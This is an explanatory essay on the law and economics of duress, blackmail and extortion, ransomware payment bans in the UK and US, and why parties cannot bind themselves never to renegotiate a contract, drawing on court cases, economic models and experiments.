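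The buyers lost because a contract made under duress stands until the victim sets it aside. Once the pressure is over, the victim can confirm the contract in words or by waiting too long to object. The victim cannot validly waive this protection while the threat lasts, since the same threat could force the waiver.

In 1978 a federation of transport workers' unions stopped the *Universe Sentinel* from leaving the Welsh port of Milford Haven until its owners met a list of demands, including a payment of $6,480 to the federation's welfare fund. In 1982 the House of Lords ordered the federation to return that payment, by three votes to two. The federation conceded that the owners had been under economic pressure strong enough to count as duress, so the dispute was about whether the pressure was legitimate, given that Parliament had protected unions in trade disputes.

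The modern test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). A person who wants to escape a contract for economic duress must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused him to enter the contract, and that he had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Times Travel sold almost nothing except tickets to and from Pakistan, and only one airline flew the route. Some travel agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, both of which the contract allowed. Losing the tickets would have put Times Travel out of business. The airline offered a new agreement that waived Times Travel's claims to past commission, and refused to let a Times Travel director take the draft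 away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed it and later sued for the money.

The airline had threatened only what it was entitled to do, but the judges unanimously held that even a threat to do something lawful can be duress. They pointed out that a blackmailer can also threaten a lawful act, such as reporting a crime to the police. In a 1937 case quoted in vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?*, Lord Atkin said that the blackmailer has to justify "not the threat, but the demand".

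Lord Hodge, for the majority, found that English courts had recognised lawful-act duress in two situations. In the first, someone exploits his knowledge of a crime by the victim or someone close to them. In 1866, the House of Lords released a father from a mortgage on his colliery, which he had given to a bank because it might otherwise have prosecuted his son for forgery. In the second, someone exposed to a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable, then forces him to drop the claim. The former chairman of a collapsed Hong Kong company did this when he used forgery and false evidence to block a plan that its liquidators needed, until they gave up their claims against him. Lord Hodge thought the airline had done nothing comparable, and that courts would rarely find this sort of duress in commercial negotiations.

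Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have used a different test. He would find a demand illegitimate if the threatening party had deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and did not believe in its own case. Times Travel failed that test too, because the airline believed it did not owe the commission. If the airline had known it owed the money and had deliberately made the agent more vulnerable, Lord Burrows would have let the agent out of the agreement, while Lord Hodge would still have asked whether the airline had used reprehensible means. Lord Hodge's approach is more predictable for large companies, but it gives little protection to a small firm that depends on a single supplier.

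### Price rises in mid-contract

A threat to break a contract usually counts as illegitimate, so disputes over mid-contract price rises tend to be about what alternatives the victim had. The most famous of these disputes, *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), arose at a remote salmon fishery. Occidental College's *Case brief* reproduces much of the opinion.

In the spring of 1900, men signed on in San Francisco to sail to Pyramid Harbor, Alaska, fish for the season and sail back. The first group was to receive $50 each and two cents for every red salmon they helped catch. A second group was promised $60, according to Quimbee's *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*. On 19 May the men stopped work and demanded $100. The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery, the season was short, and it could not find other men in time. After three days its superintendent agreed,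 but told them he had no authority to do so. When the men returned to San Francisco, the company paid only the original sums.

A federal appeals court ruled for the company because a promise needs consideration, meaning something given in return, and the men had offered only the work they already owed. The court did not mention duress. It said that enforcing the higher wage would put "a premium upon bad faith", and remarked that the men would probably have been unable to pay damages if they had left.

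The men said they had asked for more pay because the company's nets were bad. The trial judge thought this highly improbable, since a company with so much money in a cannery would want as many fish as possible. Threedy (2001), in *A Fish Story*, objects that the judge did not consider whether there could be too many fish, or whether the company might have been cutting corners on equipment. The casebook publisher Open Casebook notes another of her suggestions, that the nets were good but of a type used only at that fishery, and that the men, who were mostly new to Alaska and not fluent in English, misjudged them.

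In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), New York's highest court analysed the same tactic as duress. Loral had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the US Navy and bought precision gear parts from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin stopped deliveries under the first and demanded higher prices and an order for all the gear parts needed for the second. Loral tried the other manufacturers on its approved list, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in and later claimed back the increase. The judges split four to three in Loral's favour. All of them asked whether Loral could have bought the parts elsewhere and whether damages would have been an adequate remedy. Blackstone had disregarded threats to goods because he considered damages adequate.

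### What refusing to enforce does to the victim

In Schelling's example, a kidnapper and his captive both look for a way to bind the captive to silence so that the kidnapper can let him go. The captive could confess a guilty secret or, if he has none, do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. No court will enforce a promise of silence made to a kidnapper. That rule may protect future victims by making kidnapping less attractive, but it leaves this captive worse off.

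Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, apply this reasoning to mid-contract price rises. They would have courts drop the duress test and ask only whether the threat was credible, meaning that the seller would have breached if the buyer had refused.

Suppose again that a seller has agreed to make a machine for 100 and that it is worth 130 to the buyer. The seller's costs have risen to 115. Full expectation damages would be 30, but the buyer can collect only 10, so a breach would cost the seller only 10. The buyer may be unable to collect the rest because pursuing it would cost too much, as Schwartz warned, or because the seller is close to insolvency.

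| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the machine for 100 | −15 | +30 | 15 |
| Seller walks away and pays 10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Seller makes the machine for 110 | −5 | +20 | 15 |

The buyer would prefer the first outcome, but he can't have it, because the seller loses 15 by performing and only 10 by walking away. The buyer can either collect 10 or pay 110 for the machine, and paying 110 leaves him 10 better off. If the seller expects a court to cut the price back to 100 after delivery, he will reject a promise of 110 and walk away. The rule meant to protect the buyer will then have cost him 10. Together, the two sides will lose 15, the amount by which the machine's value exceeds its cost.

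In general, with a price *p*, a cost *c* and collectible damages *d*, the threat is credible when *c* − *p* is greater than *d*. Any price between 105 and 120 would leave both sides better off than a breach. A court could therefore enforce part of a price rise, but it would have to work out the lowest price the seller would have accepted. The buyer could also announce first that he will pay 106. The seller would then lose 9 by performing and 10 by breaching, so he could no longer credibly demand 115.

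Now suppose the seller's costs are 60. He makes 40 by performing and would lose 10 by walking away, so his demand for 110 is a bluff. Enforcing the new price would only move 10 from the buyer to the seller, because the seller would have made the machine anyway.

A buyer who knows the seller's costs will refuse if the seller is bluffing, but one who doesn't know them has to guess whether the threat is real. Giving in leaves him with a gain of 20, while refusing leaves him with 30 if the seller is bluffing and 10 if he isn't. The buyer will therefore give in whenever he thinks the threat is more likely than not to be real, so a court that enforced every price rise would reward bluffs. Under Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's rule, the buyer can agree to 110 in either case and get 10 back if the costs turn out to have been 60, so a seller with costs of 60 would gain nothing by asking.

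This depends on the court finding out what the costs were. If courts fail to recognise a real cost increase one time in five, the seller needs a rise of 12.50 to do as well as with a guaranteed 10, and the buyer can afford it because he will sometimes get it back. Believing a bluff does more harm than missing a real increase, because it makes bluffing profitable again.

The credibility test also exposes a weakness in the question the *Austin* judges asked. A buyer who has a reasonable alternative will normally take it, so almost every buyer who gives in can say he had none. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts applying the present test in effect enforce no coerced price rise. Their best example is *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), in which a supplier of brake parts was losing money and its board had decided to close the business. The supplier twice demanded 30 per cent more to keep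 going. The buyer agreed both times but later refused to pay the increases, and a federal court in Michigan declined to hold it to them because a delay would have disrupted its deliveries to carmakers. The supplier closed once the contract ended, so its threat was almost certainly genuine. If the supplier had foreseen the ruling, it would probably have closed sooner and left the buyer without parts.

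Some judges have reasoned this way. In 1882 Michigan's highest court held brewers to a higher price for ice, because their alternative had been to sue an insolvent ice company. In a 1983 judgment, Posner made the general point that a party who can't bind himself to a new price won't be offered one.

Under this test, the court in *Alaska Packers* would have asked whether the men's threat was credible. If they could not have paid damages, it was credible as long as they would rather go home than finish the season on the original terms. They were paid partly by the fish, so if they believed the nets were bad, they had less reason to stay, whether or not they were right. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar note that most accounts treat the threat as a bluff, but also mention a different view. A court applying their test to Times Travel would ask whether the airline would have ended the arrangement if it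 could not have obtained the waiver. If so, releasing Times Travel would give the next airline a reason to end its arrangement without offering terms.

### Threats made for the purpose

The strongest reply to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar is that people who profit from credible threats will create them. Suppose the seller's costs are 108. He would lose 8 by performing and 10 by breaching, so his threat to breach isn't credible. If he puts off ordering steel until his costs reach 111, he would lose 11 by performing, and the threat becomes credible. He gets the price raised to 110 and loses 1 instead of 8. The buyer pays 10 more, but the seller is only 7 better off, because the other 3 is wasted on higher costs. He could get a similar result by taking on debts that rank ahead of the buyer's claim, so that the buyer could collect less if he breached.

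Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that this weakens their case. They suggest that courts should refuse to enforce a price rise when the seller has visibly inflated his own costs. The parties could also agree at the start that the buyer will pay the machine's cost plus a margin, though that puts the whole risk of rising costs on the buyer. A seller who merely neglects to line up a second supplier, or lets a labour dispute drag on, is much harder to catch. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that such neglect costs the seller money too, but that does little to deter him if he expects to pass most of the cost on.

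Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) build this objection into the test in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*. They would let a victim escape a promise if the other side made its threat credible through an investment whose sole purpose was to transfer wealth rather than create it. Under their test, the seller who delays his steel order can't keep the price increase, but a seller whose costs rose with the market can.

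The Harvard law professor Elhauge would ask whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody had been able to make the threat. If so, it is a warning, and the agreement that follows can only benefit the parties. If not, the threat is contrived, though he argues that it may still be credible. For example, a supplier with hundreds of customers might walk away from one of them, at a loss, to frighten the rest. A test based on whether the threat was credible when the buyer gave in would lead a court to enforce the price rise that such a supplier demands. Elhauge's test would not, because a supplier that could not use threats would have no reason to walk away from a profitable sale. His test is better, though it requires a judge to work out what would have happened if nobody could make threats. In England, Lord Burrows and Lord Hodge arrived at something similar without the economics,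 as both gave weight to whether the stronger party had itself made the victim vulnerable.

A related worry is hold-up, since a buyer who expects to pay more later may spend less on preparing his factory for the machine. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar answer that he has more to fear from a breach. In the example, his preparations earn him 20 if the price rise is enforceable and 10 if it isn't. Preparations that make the machine more valuable to him may also increase the damages he can collect, which weakens the seller's threat. These answers hold when the threat would have existed anyway, but not when the prospect of an enforceable rise tempted the seller to create it.

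All these models assume that people keep contracts only when it is in their interest. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* argues that present doctrine looks better once we allow for people who try to do what the law requires. In the example, a conscientious seller with costs of 115 might deliver for 100 and take the loss if he thinks the law forbids him to use a breach as a bargaining tool. If courts told him they would enforce a price rise won by a credible threat, he might start making threats.

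The reply about created threats is strongest for kidnapping, where the captive is in danger only because somebody wanted a ransom. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge in *Credible Coercion* (2004) that releasing a coerced party from his promise can help him if it deters people from making threats in the first place. A court that enforced ransom promises would encourage kidnappers, even if each captive gained from being able to make such a promise. But refusing to enforce them deters only kidnappers who expect to be paid later, and most want cash before they let anyone go. Legislatures therefore punish the threat itself, and some have also forbidden victims to pay.

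## Extortion and blackmail as crimes, and laws that forbid paying

Punishing people who make threats and forbidding victims to pay can both make threats unprofitable, but they work in different ways.

### What each response does to the threatener's gain

Suppose a gang locks a company's files and demands 100 to unlock them. Each attack costs the gang 20 and half its victims pay, so it collects 50 per attack on average and makes a profit of 30.

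| Legal response | Average payment | Average cost, with any punishment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Promises to pay are void, but the gang takes its money first | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| One chance in ten of a punishment as bad as losing 400 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| One chance in a hundred of the same punishment | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| Ban on paying, after which one victim in ten still pays | 10 | 20 | −10 |
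| The same ban, covering only one victim in twenty | 48 | 20 | 28 |

Voiding a victim's promise to pay would hurt only a gang that let its victims pay later. Punishment works if the police can reach the gang, but they seldom can when it operates from a country that won't cooperate. The main attraction of a ban on paying is that it doesn't depend on catching the gang.

The last row assumes that the gang cannot tell in advance which victims the ban covers. It may find out once it is inside the network, but by then it has already spent most of its money. Suppose that 15 of the 20 goes on getting in and only 5 on locking the files. A gang that finds it has broken into a covered council can still expect to collect 10 by spending another 5, so it goes ahead. To stop it at that point, the ban would have to push the share of covered victims who pay below one in twenty.

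### What the statutes punish

Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, defines blackmail as making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or to cause someone else a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The maximum sentence is fourteen years.

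A lender who threatens to sue over an unpaid £500 meets both conditions. If he threatens instead to tell the borrower's wife about an affair, he still has good grounds for demanding the money, but he would struggle to persuade a jury that he thought this was a proper way to collect it.

The main US federal statute on extortion is the Hobbs Act, which Congress passed in 1946 to combat racketeering. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison, according to the text on GovInfo. The Act defines extortion as obtaining property from another person "with his consent", where the extortionist induced that consent by the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, or obtained the property "under color of official right". Robbery means taking property against the victim's will. Because consent is part of the crime of extortion, a victim does not waive the law's protection by agreeing to pay.

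The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2402 Hobbs Act Generally* explains that fear includes fear of economic harm, and that a public official can commit extortion without doing anything to induce the payment. A supplier who threatens to stop deliveries unless the price rises also causes fear of economic harm, so the distinction between extortion and hard bargaining depends on the word "wrongful".

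In English law, blackmail covers threats of violence as well as threats to reveal secrets. Economists usually separate the two. In his 1993 article *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, Shavell uses blackmail for threats to expose information, extortion for threats of future injury to a person or their property, and robbery for threats of immediate physical harm.

### Why threatening a lawful act can be a crime

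Laws against blackmail are harder to explain than laws against threatening to burn down a house, because arson is already a crime, while a blackmailer may threaten to do something legal. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* gives the example of someone who knows that an acquaintance is having an affair. He can legally tell the man's wife or keep quiet, but he commits a crime if he threatens to tell her unless the man pays him $100, even if the man thinks $100 is a bargain.

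English judges punished blackmail long before anyone had a theory of why it should be a crime. *An Economic Analysis of Blackmail* cites a 1776 case in which they treated getting money from a man by threatening to accuse him of sodomy as robbery. That accusation could ruin a man whether or not it was true. It is less clear why the law should protect someone from a threat to reveal a true secret that anyone may lawfully reveal.

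The economist Ronald Coase, in a lecture published in 1988, objected that blackmail is wasteful because the blackmailer spends time and money uncovering information and is then paid to conceal it. If he spends 30 to discover an affair and collects 100 for his silence, the 100 only changes hands, and the 30 has produced nothing. A newspaper that spent 30 on the same discovery would at least inform its readers. Some blackmailers learn the secret by accident and spend nothing, so the argument does not apply to them.

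James Lindgren, an American law professor, proposed in 1984 that the blackmailer's wrong is to bargain with leverage that belongs to someone else. An employee who threatens to quit unless she gets a rise is bargaining with her own labour. The acquaintance is bargaining with the wife's interest in knowing about the affair, and someone who hides a theft for money is bargaining with the interests of the owner and the police. The theory fits the affair and the theft well, but it fits a threat to publish an embarrassing photograph badly, because no particular person has a claim to see it. The wife is also no worse off than if the acquaintance had kept quiet without payment, which is lawful.

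Shavell argued that if blackmail were legal, people would avoid lawful but embarrassing conduct, or spend money hiding it, for fear of blackmail, even before anyone threatened them. This also applies to a blackmailer who learned the secret by accident, because the fear does not depend on how he learned it. But fear of gossip can have the same effect, and gossip is usually legal. The argument also gives no reason to protect a thief from blackmail, since society wants to deter theft. Hush money is still a poor deterrent, because a blackmailer who takes it has a reason to keep the theft from the police.

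Coase's argument seems strongest for people who go looking for secrets, and Shavell's for those who come across them. Together they also make sense of the English rule that blackmail requires a demand. If the man having the affair offers $100 unprompted and his acquaintance accepts, there is no blackmail, even though the silence and the price are the same as before. But people who can only wait for an offer have little reason to hunt for secrets, and others have less reason to fear them.

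Elhauge's test for duress supports the same conclusion, because a person who spends money to discover a secret so that he can sell his silence would not have done so if he could not threaten to reveal it.

### Captured ships and kidnapped relatives

A payment ban is a commitment the law imposes on victims. It works like the bet Schelling's house buyer made, except that it also binds people who would never have chosen it. The ban has to be mandatory, because a victim who could waive it would do so as soon as the demand arrived.

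In 1782 the British Parliament prohibited the ransoming of British ships from the enemy and made ransom bills void. In the wars of the eighteenth century, a privateer (a private ship licensed to attack enemy trade) often released a captured merchant ship in return for such a bill, the master's written promise that the owner would pay. The captor might keep one of the crew as a hostage until the money came. Before the ban, English judges had enforced some of these bills for French captors, consistent with Hobbes's view that promises to pay ransom are binding.

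Ransom had let the privateer take his profit and go straight on to the next ship. Without ransom, he had to send the captured ship to a friendly port with some of his own men aboard, and the Royal Navy might retake it on the way. The ban made capture less profitable, though he could still sell any ship that arrived. It also hurt owners who would rather have paid and kept their ships.

Italy applied the idea to kidnapping in 1991, after two decades in which gangs had seized hundreds of people for ransom. The new law had courts freeze the assets of the victim and close family so that they could not easily raise the ransom. Kidnappings for ransom became rare during the 1990s, but they had already been falling since the late 1970s and the police had become better at finding the gangs, so it is unclear how much the freeze contributed. The law also gave families a reason not to go to the police,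 because prosecutors could freeze their money only once they knew about the kidnapping.

A kidnapper who gets no ransom cannot sell the captive, but a ransomware gang, like a privateer with a captured ship, may still have something to sell. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) notes that criminals can sell stolen data or use it for fraud, so an attack can earn them money even if every victim refuses to pay.

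### The British plan and the American bans

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files, steals them, or both. The victim may pay for a key to unlock the files, or for a promise not to publish them. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who can commit neither to carrying out his threat nor to dropping it after payment, a limit that may not apply to an AI agent. As Schelling's argument implies, he gets nothing if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. If it would benefit him, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat once the victim has paid. By that reasoning, paying to keep data private is a worse bargain than paying for a key, because the gang keeps its copy and can demand more money.

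In January 2025 the Home Office proposed banning ransomware payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. Its *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the bodies it covered. The survey had only 233 respondents, all self-selected, and their expectations are not evidence of what criminals will do.

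In mid-2026 the UK's plan to ban ransomware payments seemed to have stalled, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislation for the year. The government revived the plan on 3 December 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world*, the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals and infrastructure providers, and will go into the National Security Bill. Medium and large companies outside the ban will have to report attacks.

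The UK's ban on ransomware payments by public sector and critical infrastructure organisations is government policy but not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that organisations could face fines, and that the ban will also cover payments to gangs that steal data without locking it. The announcement left out an earlier proposal to require other businesses to notify the government before paying.

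For several years, some American states have banned public bodies from paying ransomware demands. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) describes the first two bans. North Carolina forbids state agencies, local governments, public schools and the state university to pay attackers or communicate with them, with no exceptions. Florida forbids its state agencies, counties and municipalities to pay or otherwise comply with a demand. By July 2024 Tennessee also restricted payments by public bodies, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024), while private companies remained generally free to pay.

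### Whether a ban deters attackers

The published evidence from these states is mostly opinion from the first year. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst interviewed by The Record, was surprised that gangs had not attacked North Carolina more often out of spite. That could mean that the ban was working, or that gangs had not noticed it. He also found that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, so a ban could not change their behaviour much. A practitioner quoted by StateScoop said it was too early to tell whether the bans worked.

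British figures on how often public bodies pay are no clearer. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey by the security company Semperis in which 83 per cent of public sector organisations had paid a ransom in the past year. That is hard to reconcile with the government's policy of not paying, and with the Home Office's central estimate that 22 per cent of victims pay. Semperis sells protection against such attacks, so its figure needs independent support.

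Worldwide, payments have fallen without any national ban. Help Net Security, citing the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, down for the second year in a row, and that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid. In the example above, if the share of victims who pay fell from half to 30 per cent, the gang's average gain would drop from 30 to 10, which is still enough to keep it in business.

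The Home Office expects the ban to make public bodies unattractive targets, but it sees little risk that gangs will turn to other businesses, because their attacks are opportunistic. These claims are hard to reconcile. If gangs attack whatever is vulnerable, the ban won't protect hospitals much, though it could help everyone a little by reducing the gangs' income. It would deter attacks on hospitals more if gangs pick their victims, but then they could attack private firms instead.

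Experts at a meeting held by the think tank RUSI doubted even that. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) reports that some participants accepted that criminals would probably receive fewer payments, but noted that British victims are probably only a single-digit percentage of the world total. One thought the attackers were unlikely to know which organisations Britain counts as critical infrastructure. Schelling's house buyer had to make sure the seller knew about his bet, and a payment ban likewise deters only criminals who have heard of it and believe it. A ban that many countries adopted would be better known and would cost the gangs more. In 2023, 40 members of an international group agreed in a non-binding statement that institutions under their governments would not pay ransoms.

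### Who bears the cost of the test

Gangs have a reason to attack states that ban payment, even at a loss. Brett Callow, another analyst interviewed by The Record, argued that if gangs stopped attacking those states, other states would introduce bans too. A gang may therefore attack a council that cannot pay in order to discourage other legislatures from passing a ban.

Suppose that gangs attack ten hospitals a year. Each would lose 150 by refusing to pay a ransom of 100, so without a ban they all pay and together lose 1,000. If all of them obey a ban, ten attacks cost them 1,500. The ban makes these hospitals better off as a group only once attacks have fallen by more than a third. Victims who would have refused anyway gain from any fall in attacks.

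The extra cost would be smaller if paying seldom helped. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 that found average costs, excluding any ransom, of $5.06 million for victims who paid and $5.17 million for those who did not. But the victims who paid may have been the worst hit, and might have lost far more by refusing. The Home Office calls the evidence on recovery costs mixed and does not put a money value on the ban's benefits.

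A 2020 ransomware attack left about 135,000 people in Redcar and Cleveland without online council services, and the council put its losses at around £8.7 million. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for London hospitals, led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Participants at the RUSI meeting worried most about schools, councils and small firms, which have little money for better defences, and many thought the government should increase its support before legislating. Alongside the ban, the government announced £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses, although most of the ban's burden will fall on public bodies. Its latest budget separately set aside £154 million for national cyber defences.

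If refusing to pay would put patients' lives at risk, ministers would have to decide whether to uphold the ban. MacColl and colleagues describe the dilemma that a ban without an exemption could lead to deaths, but gangs would learn from an exemption which victims can still pay, and so which threats to make. Some large infrastructure companies might also try to pay through offices or subsidiaries abroad, which a school cannot do.

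An organisation that pays a ransom secretly gives the gang a new way to extort it. Liska described a school that hides a ransom in the monthly fee it pays the firm handling the incident. The gang could later use its records of the negotiation to threaten to reveal the payment unless the school paid again.

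## Renegotiation: why parties cannot bind themselves never to change a contract

The parties to a contract can later agree to change it, even if it says that they may not. They therefore cannot use a contract to create the kind of ban that the law can impose on paying ransoms, which victims have no power to lift.

### The clause that forbids a change

The best-known statement of this limit comes from Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), a dispute over mining claims in the Yukon. In the opinion, which is on the New York Courts website, he wrote that a "clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other". If two people sign a second contract that contradicts the first, the second one counts, because "no limitation self-imposed can destroy their power to contract again".

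Most clauses of this kind require only that any change be in writing. The UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018) decided whether such a clause works. Rock had taken an office in London for twelve months, under a licence that required both sides to sign any variation. By February 2012 it owed more than £12,000. Its director proposed to a credit controller at MWB that Rock pay off the arrears over the rest of the term. They discussed it by telephone, and the trial judge found that she had agreed, though she denied it. Her boss rejected the plan, and MWB locked Rock out and sued for the arrears.

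The Court of Appeal followed Cardozo's logic and held that the two sides, by agreeing on the telephone, had also agreed to drop the writing requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Sumption, for the majority, said that people who ignore a clause requiring written changes have probably forgotten it rather than decided to abandon it. He thought businesses had good reasons for such clauses, which prevent arguments about what somebody said on the telephone and help a company stop its staff from agreeing to changes they have no authority to make. He also noted that the Vienna Convention on international sales, which 89 states had ratified, allows oral contracts and still enforces these clauses. Under the doctrine of estoppel, a party that has led the other to rely on an oral change may lose the right to invoke the clause, but the oral promise alone is not enough.

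Some of Lord Sumption's reasoning goes further than the decision. He said that parties are free to agree what they like until they sign, and afterwards only as far as the contract allows. Taken literally, that would let two companies rule out every future change. But the clause in the case restricted only the form of a change. MWB and Rock could have rescheduled the arrears, or deleted the clause itself, at any time by signing a written agreement.

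American sales law also enforces clauses that bar oral changes. But courts will not enforce clauses that bar all changes. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) cites the Restatement and decisions from New York, Missouri and Utah for this rule. Parties can therefore choose the form a future change must take, but they cannot give up in advance the power to make one.

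### Why the seller does not invest

A simple game illustrates a drawback of this freedom. A seller can adapt a unit to one buyer's needs at a cost of 8. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands, 22 once adapted, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it therefore adds 12 in value, 4 more than it costs. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can check, so the contract price cannot depend on it.

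Suppose the buyer and seller have no contract, and the buyer names a single price at the end. A seller who has spent 8 adapting the unit will accept an offer of 1, because he loses 7 if he accepts and 8 if he refuses. The buyer knows this and offers 1, whether the unit is worth 10 or 22 to him. The seller foresees that he will get 1 either way, so he does not spend 8 to adapt the unit.

A contract that fixes the price at 15 does no better. The seller gets 15 whatever he does, so he does not spend the 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so he refuses to sign.

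An option works if it is firm, meaning that the buyer may buy at 15 after seeing the unit, and no sale can follow if he declines. He will pay 15 for an adapted unit, which is worth 22, but not for an unadapted one, which is worth 10. The seller therefore adapts the unit, and each side makes 7.

Now suppose the buyer may let the option lapse and make a new offer. Once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer declines to pay 15 and offers 1. The seller accepts because he would otherwise get nothing. He foresees this at the start, so he does not adapt the unit, and in theory the renegotiable option is worth no more than having no contract.

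Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested these rules in a laboratory experiment with 960 people, reported in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* The figures below come from *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents played the same game. Each pair played once, and amounts are in euros. A pair in which someone refused to take part or sign counts as one without investment.

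| Contract | Does the seller adapt, in theory? | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option at 15, which the buyer may replace with a new offer | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |
| Firm option at 15 | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |

People invested far more often than the theory predicts, even with no contract. Many sellers evidently expected the buyer to share the gain, which a concern for fairness could explain. But fairness does not explain why the renegotiable option raised investment by another 26 percentage points. The buyer can name any price with or without the option, so a model in which people care about each other's payoffs predicts the same investment either way.

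Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, meaning that it shaped what each side felt entitled to, an idea they took from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. On this account, a seller who has adapted the unit under an option at 15 feels entitled to 15, and might angrily reject an offer of 1 even though accepting it would leave him better off. A buyer who agrees, or who fears that refusal, pays the 15. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder report experiments in which the effect persisted when the parties could revise the contract after signing.

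The renegotiable option closed about half the gap between no contract and the firm option, much more than theory predicts. But the amounts were small and the players were spending their own winnings. A purchasing department with a savings target may feel less bound to pay a price of 15 when it has no duty to.

The firm option also depended on the experimenters' ban on renegotiation, which a court would not impose. Outside the laboratory, once the option has lapsed, the seller has a unit that is worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. Whatever their contract says, the two can sign a new one at a price of 1. The seller would get little help from the law of duress, because the buyer has only declined an option he was free to decline.

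### Contracts nobody could change

Christine Jolls, an American law professor, proposed in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997) that courts let parties rule out any later modification. Judges could easily apply such a rule. In the game, a court could treat any sale of the unit as a sale at 15. The seller could then accept the offer of 1, hand over the unit and gain by suing for the other 14. A buyer who expected this would have no reason to offer 1. He would pay 15 for an adapted unit and refuse an unadapted one.

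The case for letting parties bind themselves never to change a contract also covers changes that neither side forces on the other. Suppose a firm promises a manager a bonus of 100 if a product launch succeeds. Her hard work raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 per cent, but the firm cannot see how hard she works. Just before the launch, she would rather have 70 for certain than an 80 per cent chance of 100, and the firm would save 10 on average, so both would agree to the swap. But a manager who expects the swap has no reason to work hard, so both might want to rule it out when they sign.

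Kevin Davis took up the subject in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, a 2006 article in the New York University Law Review. As the title implies, the proposal matters only if people want such contracts, and there is reason to expect that few would, since parties can already make a change difficult by giving more people a say in it. An American company that sells bonds to the public, for example, generally cannot cut what it owes a bondholder without that bondholder's consent. The Restatement also lets two parties make an irrevocable promise to benefit an outsider, which they can cancel only with the outsider's consent. But an outsider with nothing else at stake may sell that consent cheaply.

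The main objection to unchangeable contracts is that they will sometimes be badly wrong. If the buyer and seller of a machine had ruled out changes and the seller's costs rose, they could not agree on a higher price to keep him from walking away. The case for penalty clauses and for court orders to perform also assumes that a seller can pay the buyer to release him when performance would be wasteful. A clause against changes would prevent this, and he would have to build the machine.

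Courts already try to tell the two kinds of change apart. Under the Restatement, a change binds without anything new in return if it is fair in light of events the parties did not anticipate. Rhode Island's highest court used this idea in *Angel v. Murray* (1974) to enforce a pay rise for a contractor whose costs had grown substantially and unexpectedly. Holden and Malani argue that judges often cannot verify the facts this test depends on. They also reject Jolls's proposal as too extreme, because they think parties can block harmful changes and still allow useful ones.

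### Designing the renegotiation in advance

The first of their methods sets rules for the later bargaining. They illustrate it with invented figures for Apple, which buys glass for its phones, and Corning, which makes the glass. A unit costs Corning 16 and is worth 32 to Apple. Corning can spend 5 to cut its cost to 10, and Apple can spend 5 to raise the value to 40. Both investments are worth making, but if the two later split any gain evenly, Corning keeps only 3 of the 6 it saves and Apple only 4 of the 8 it adds. Each would get back less than the 5 it spent, so neither invests, and together they make 16 instead of 20.

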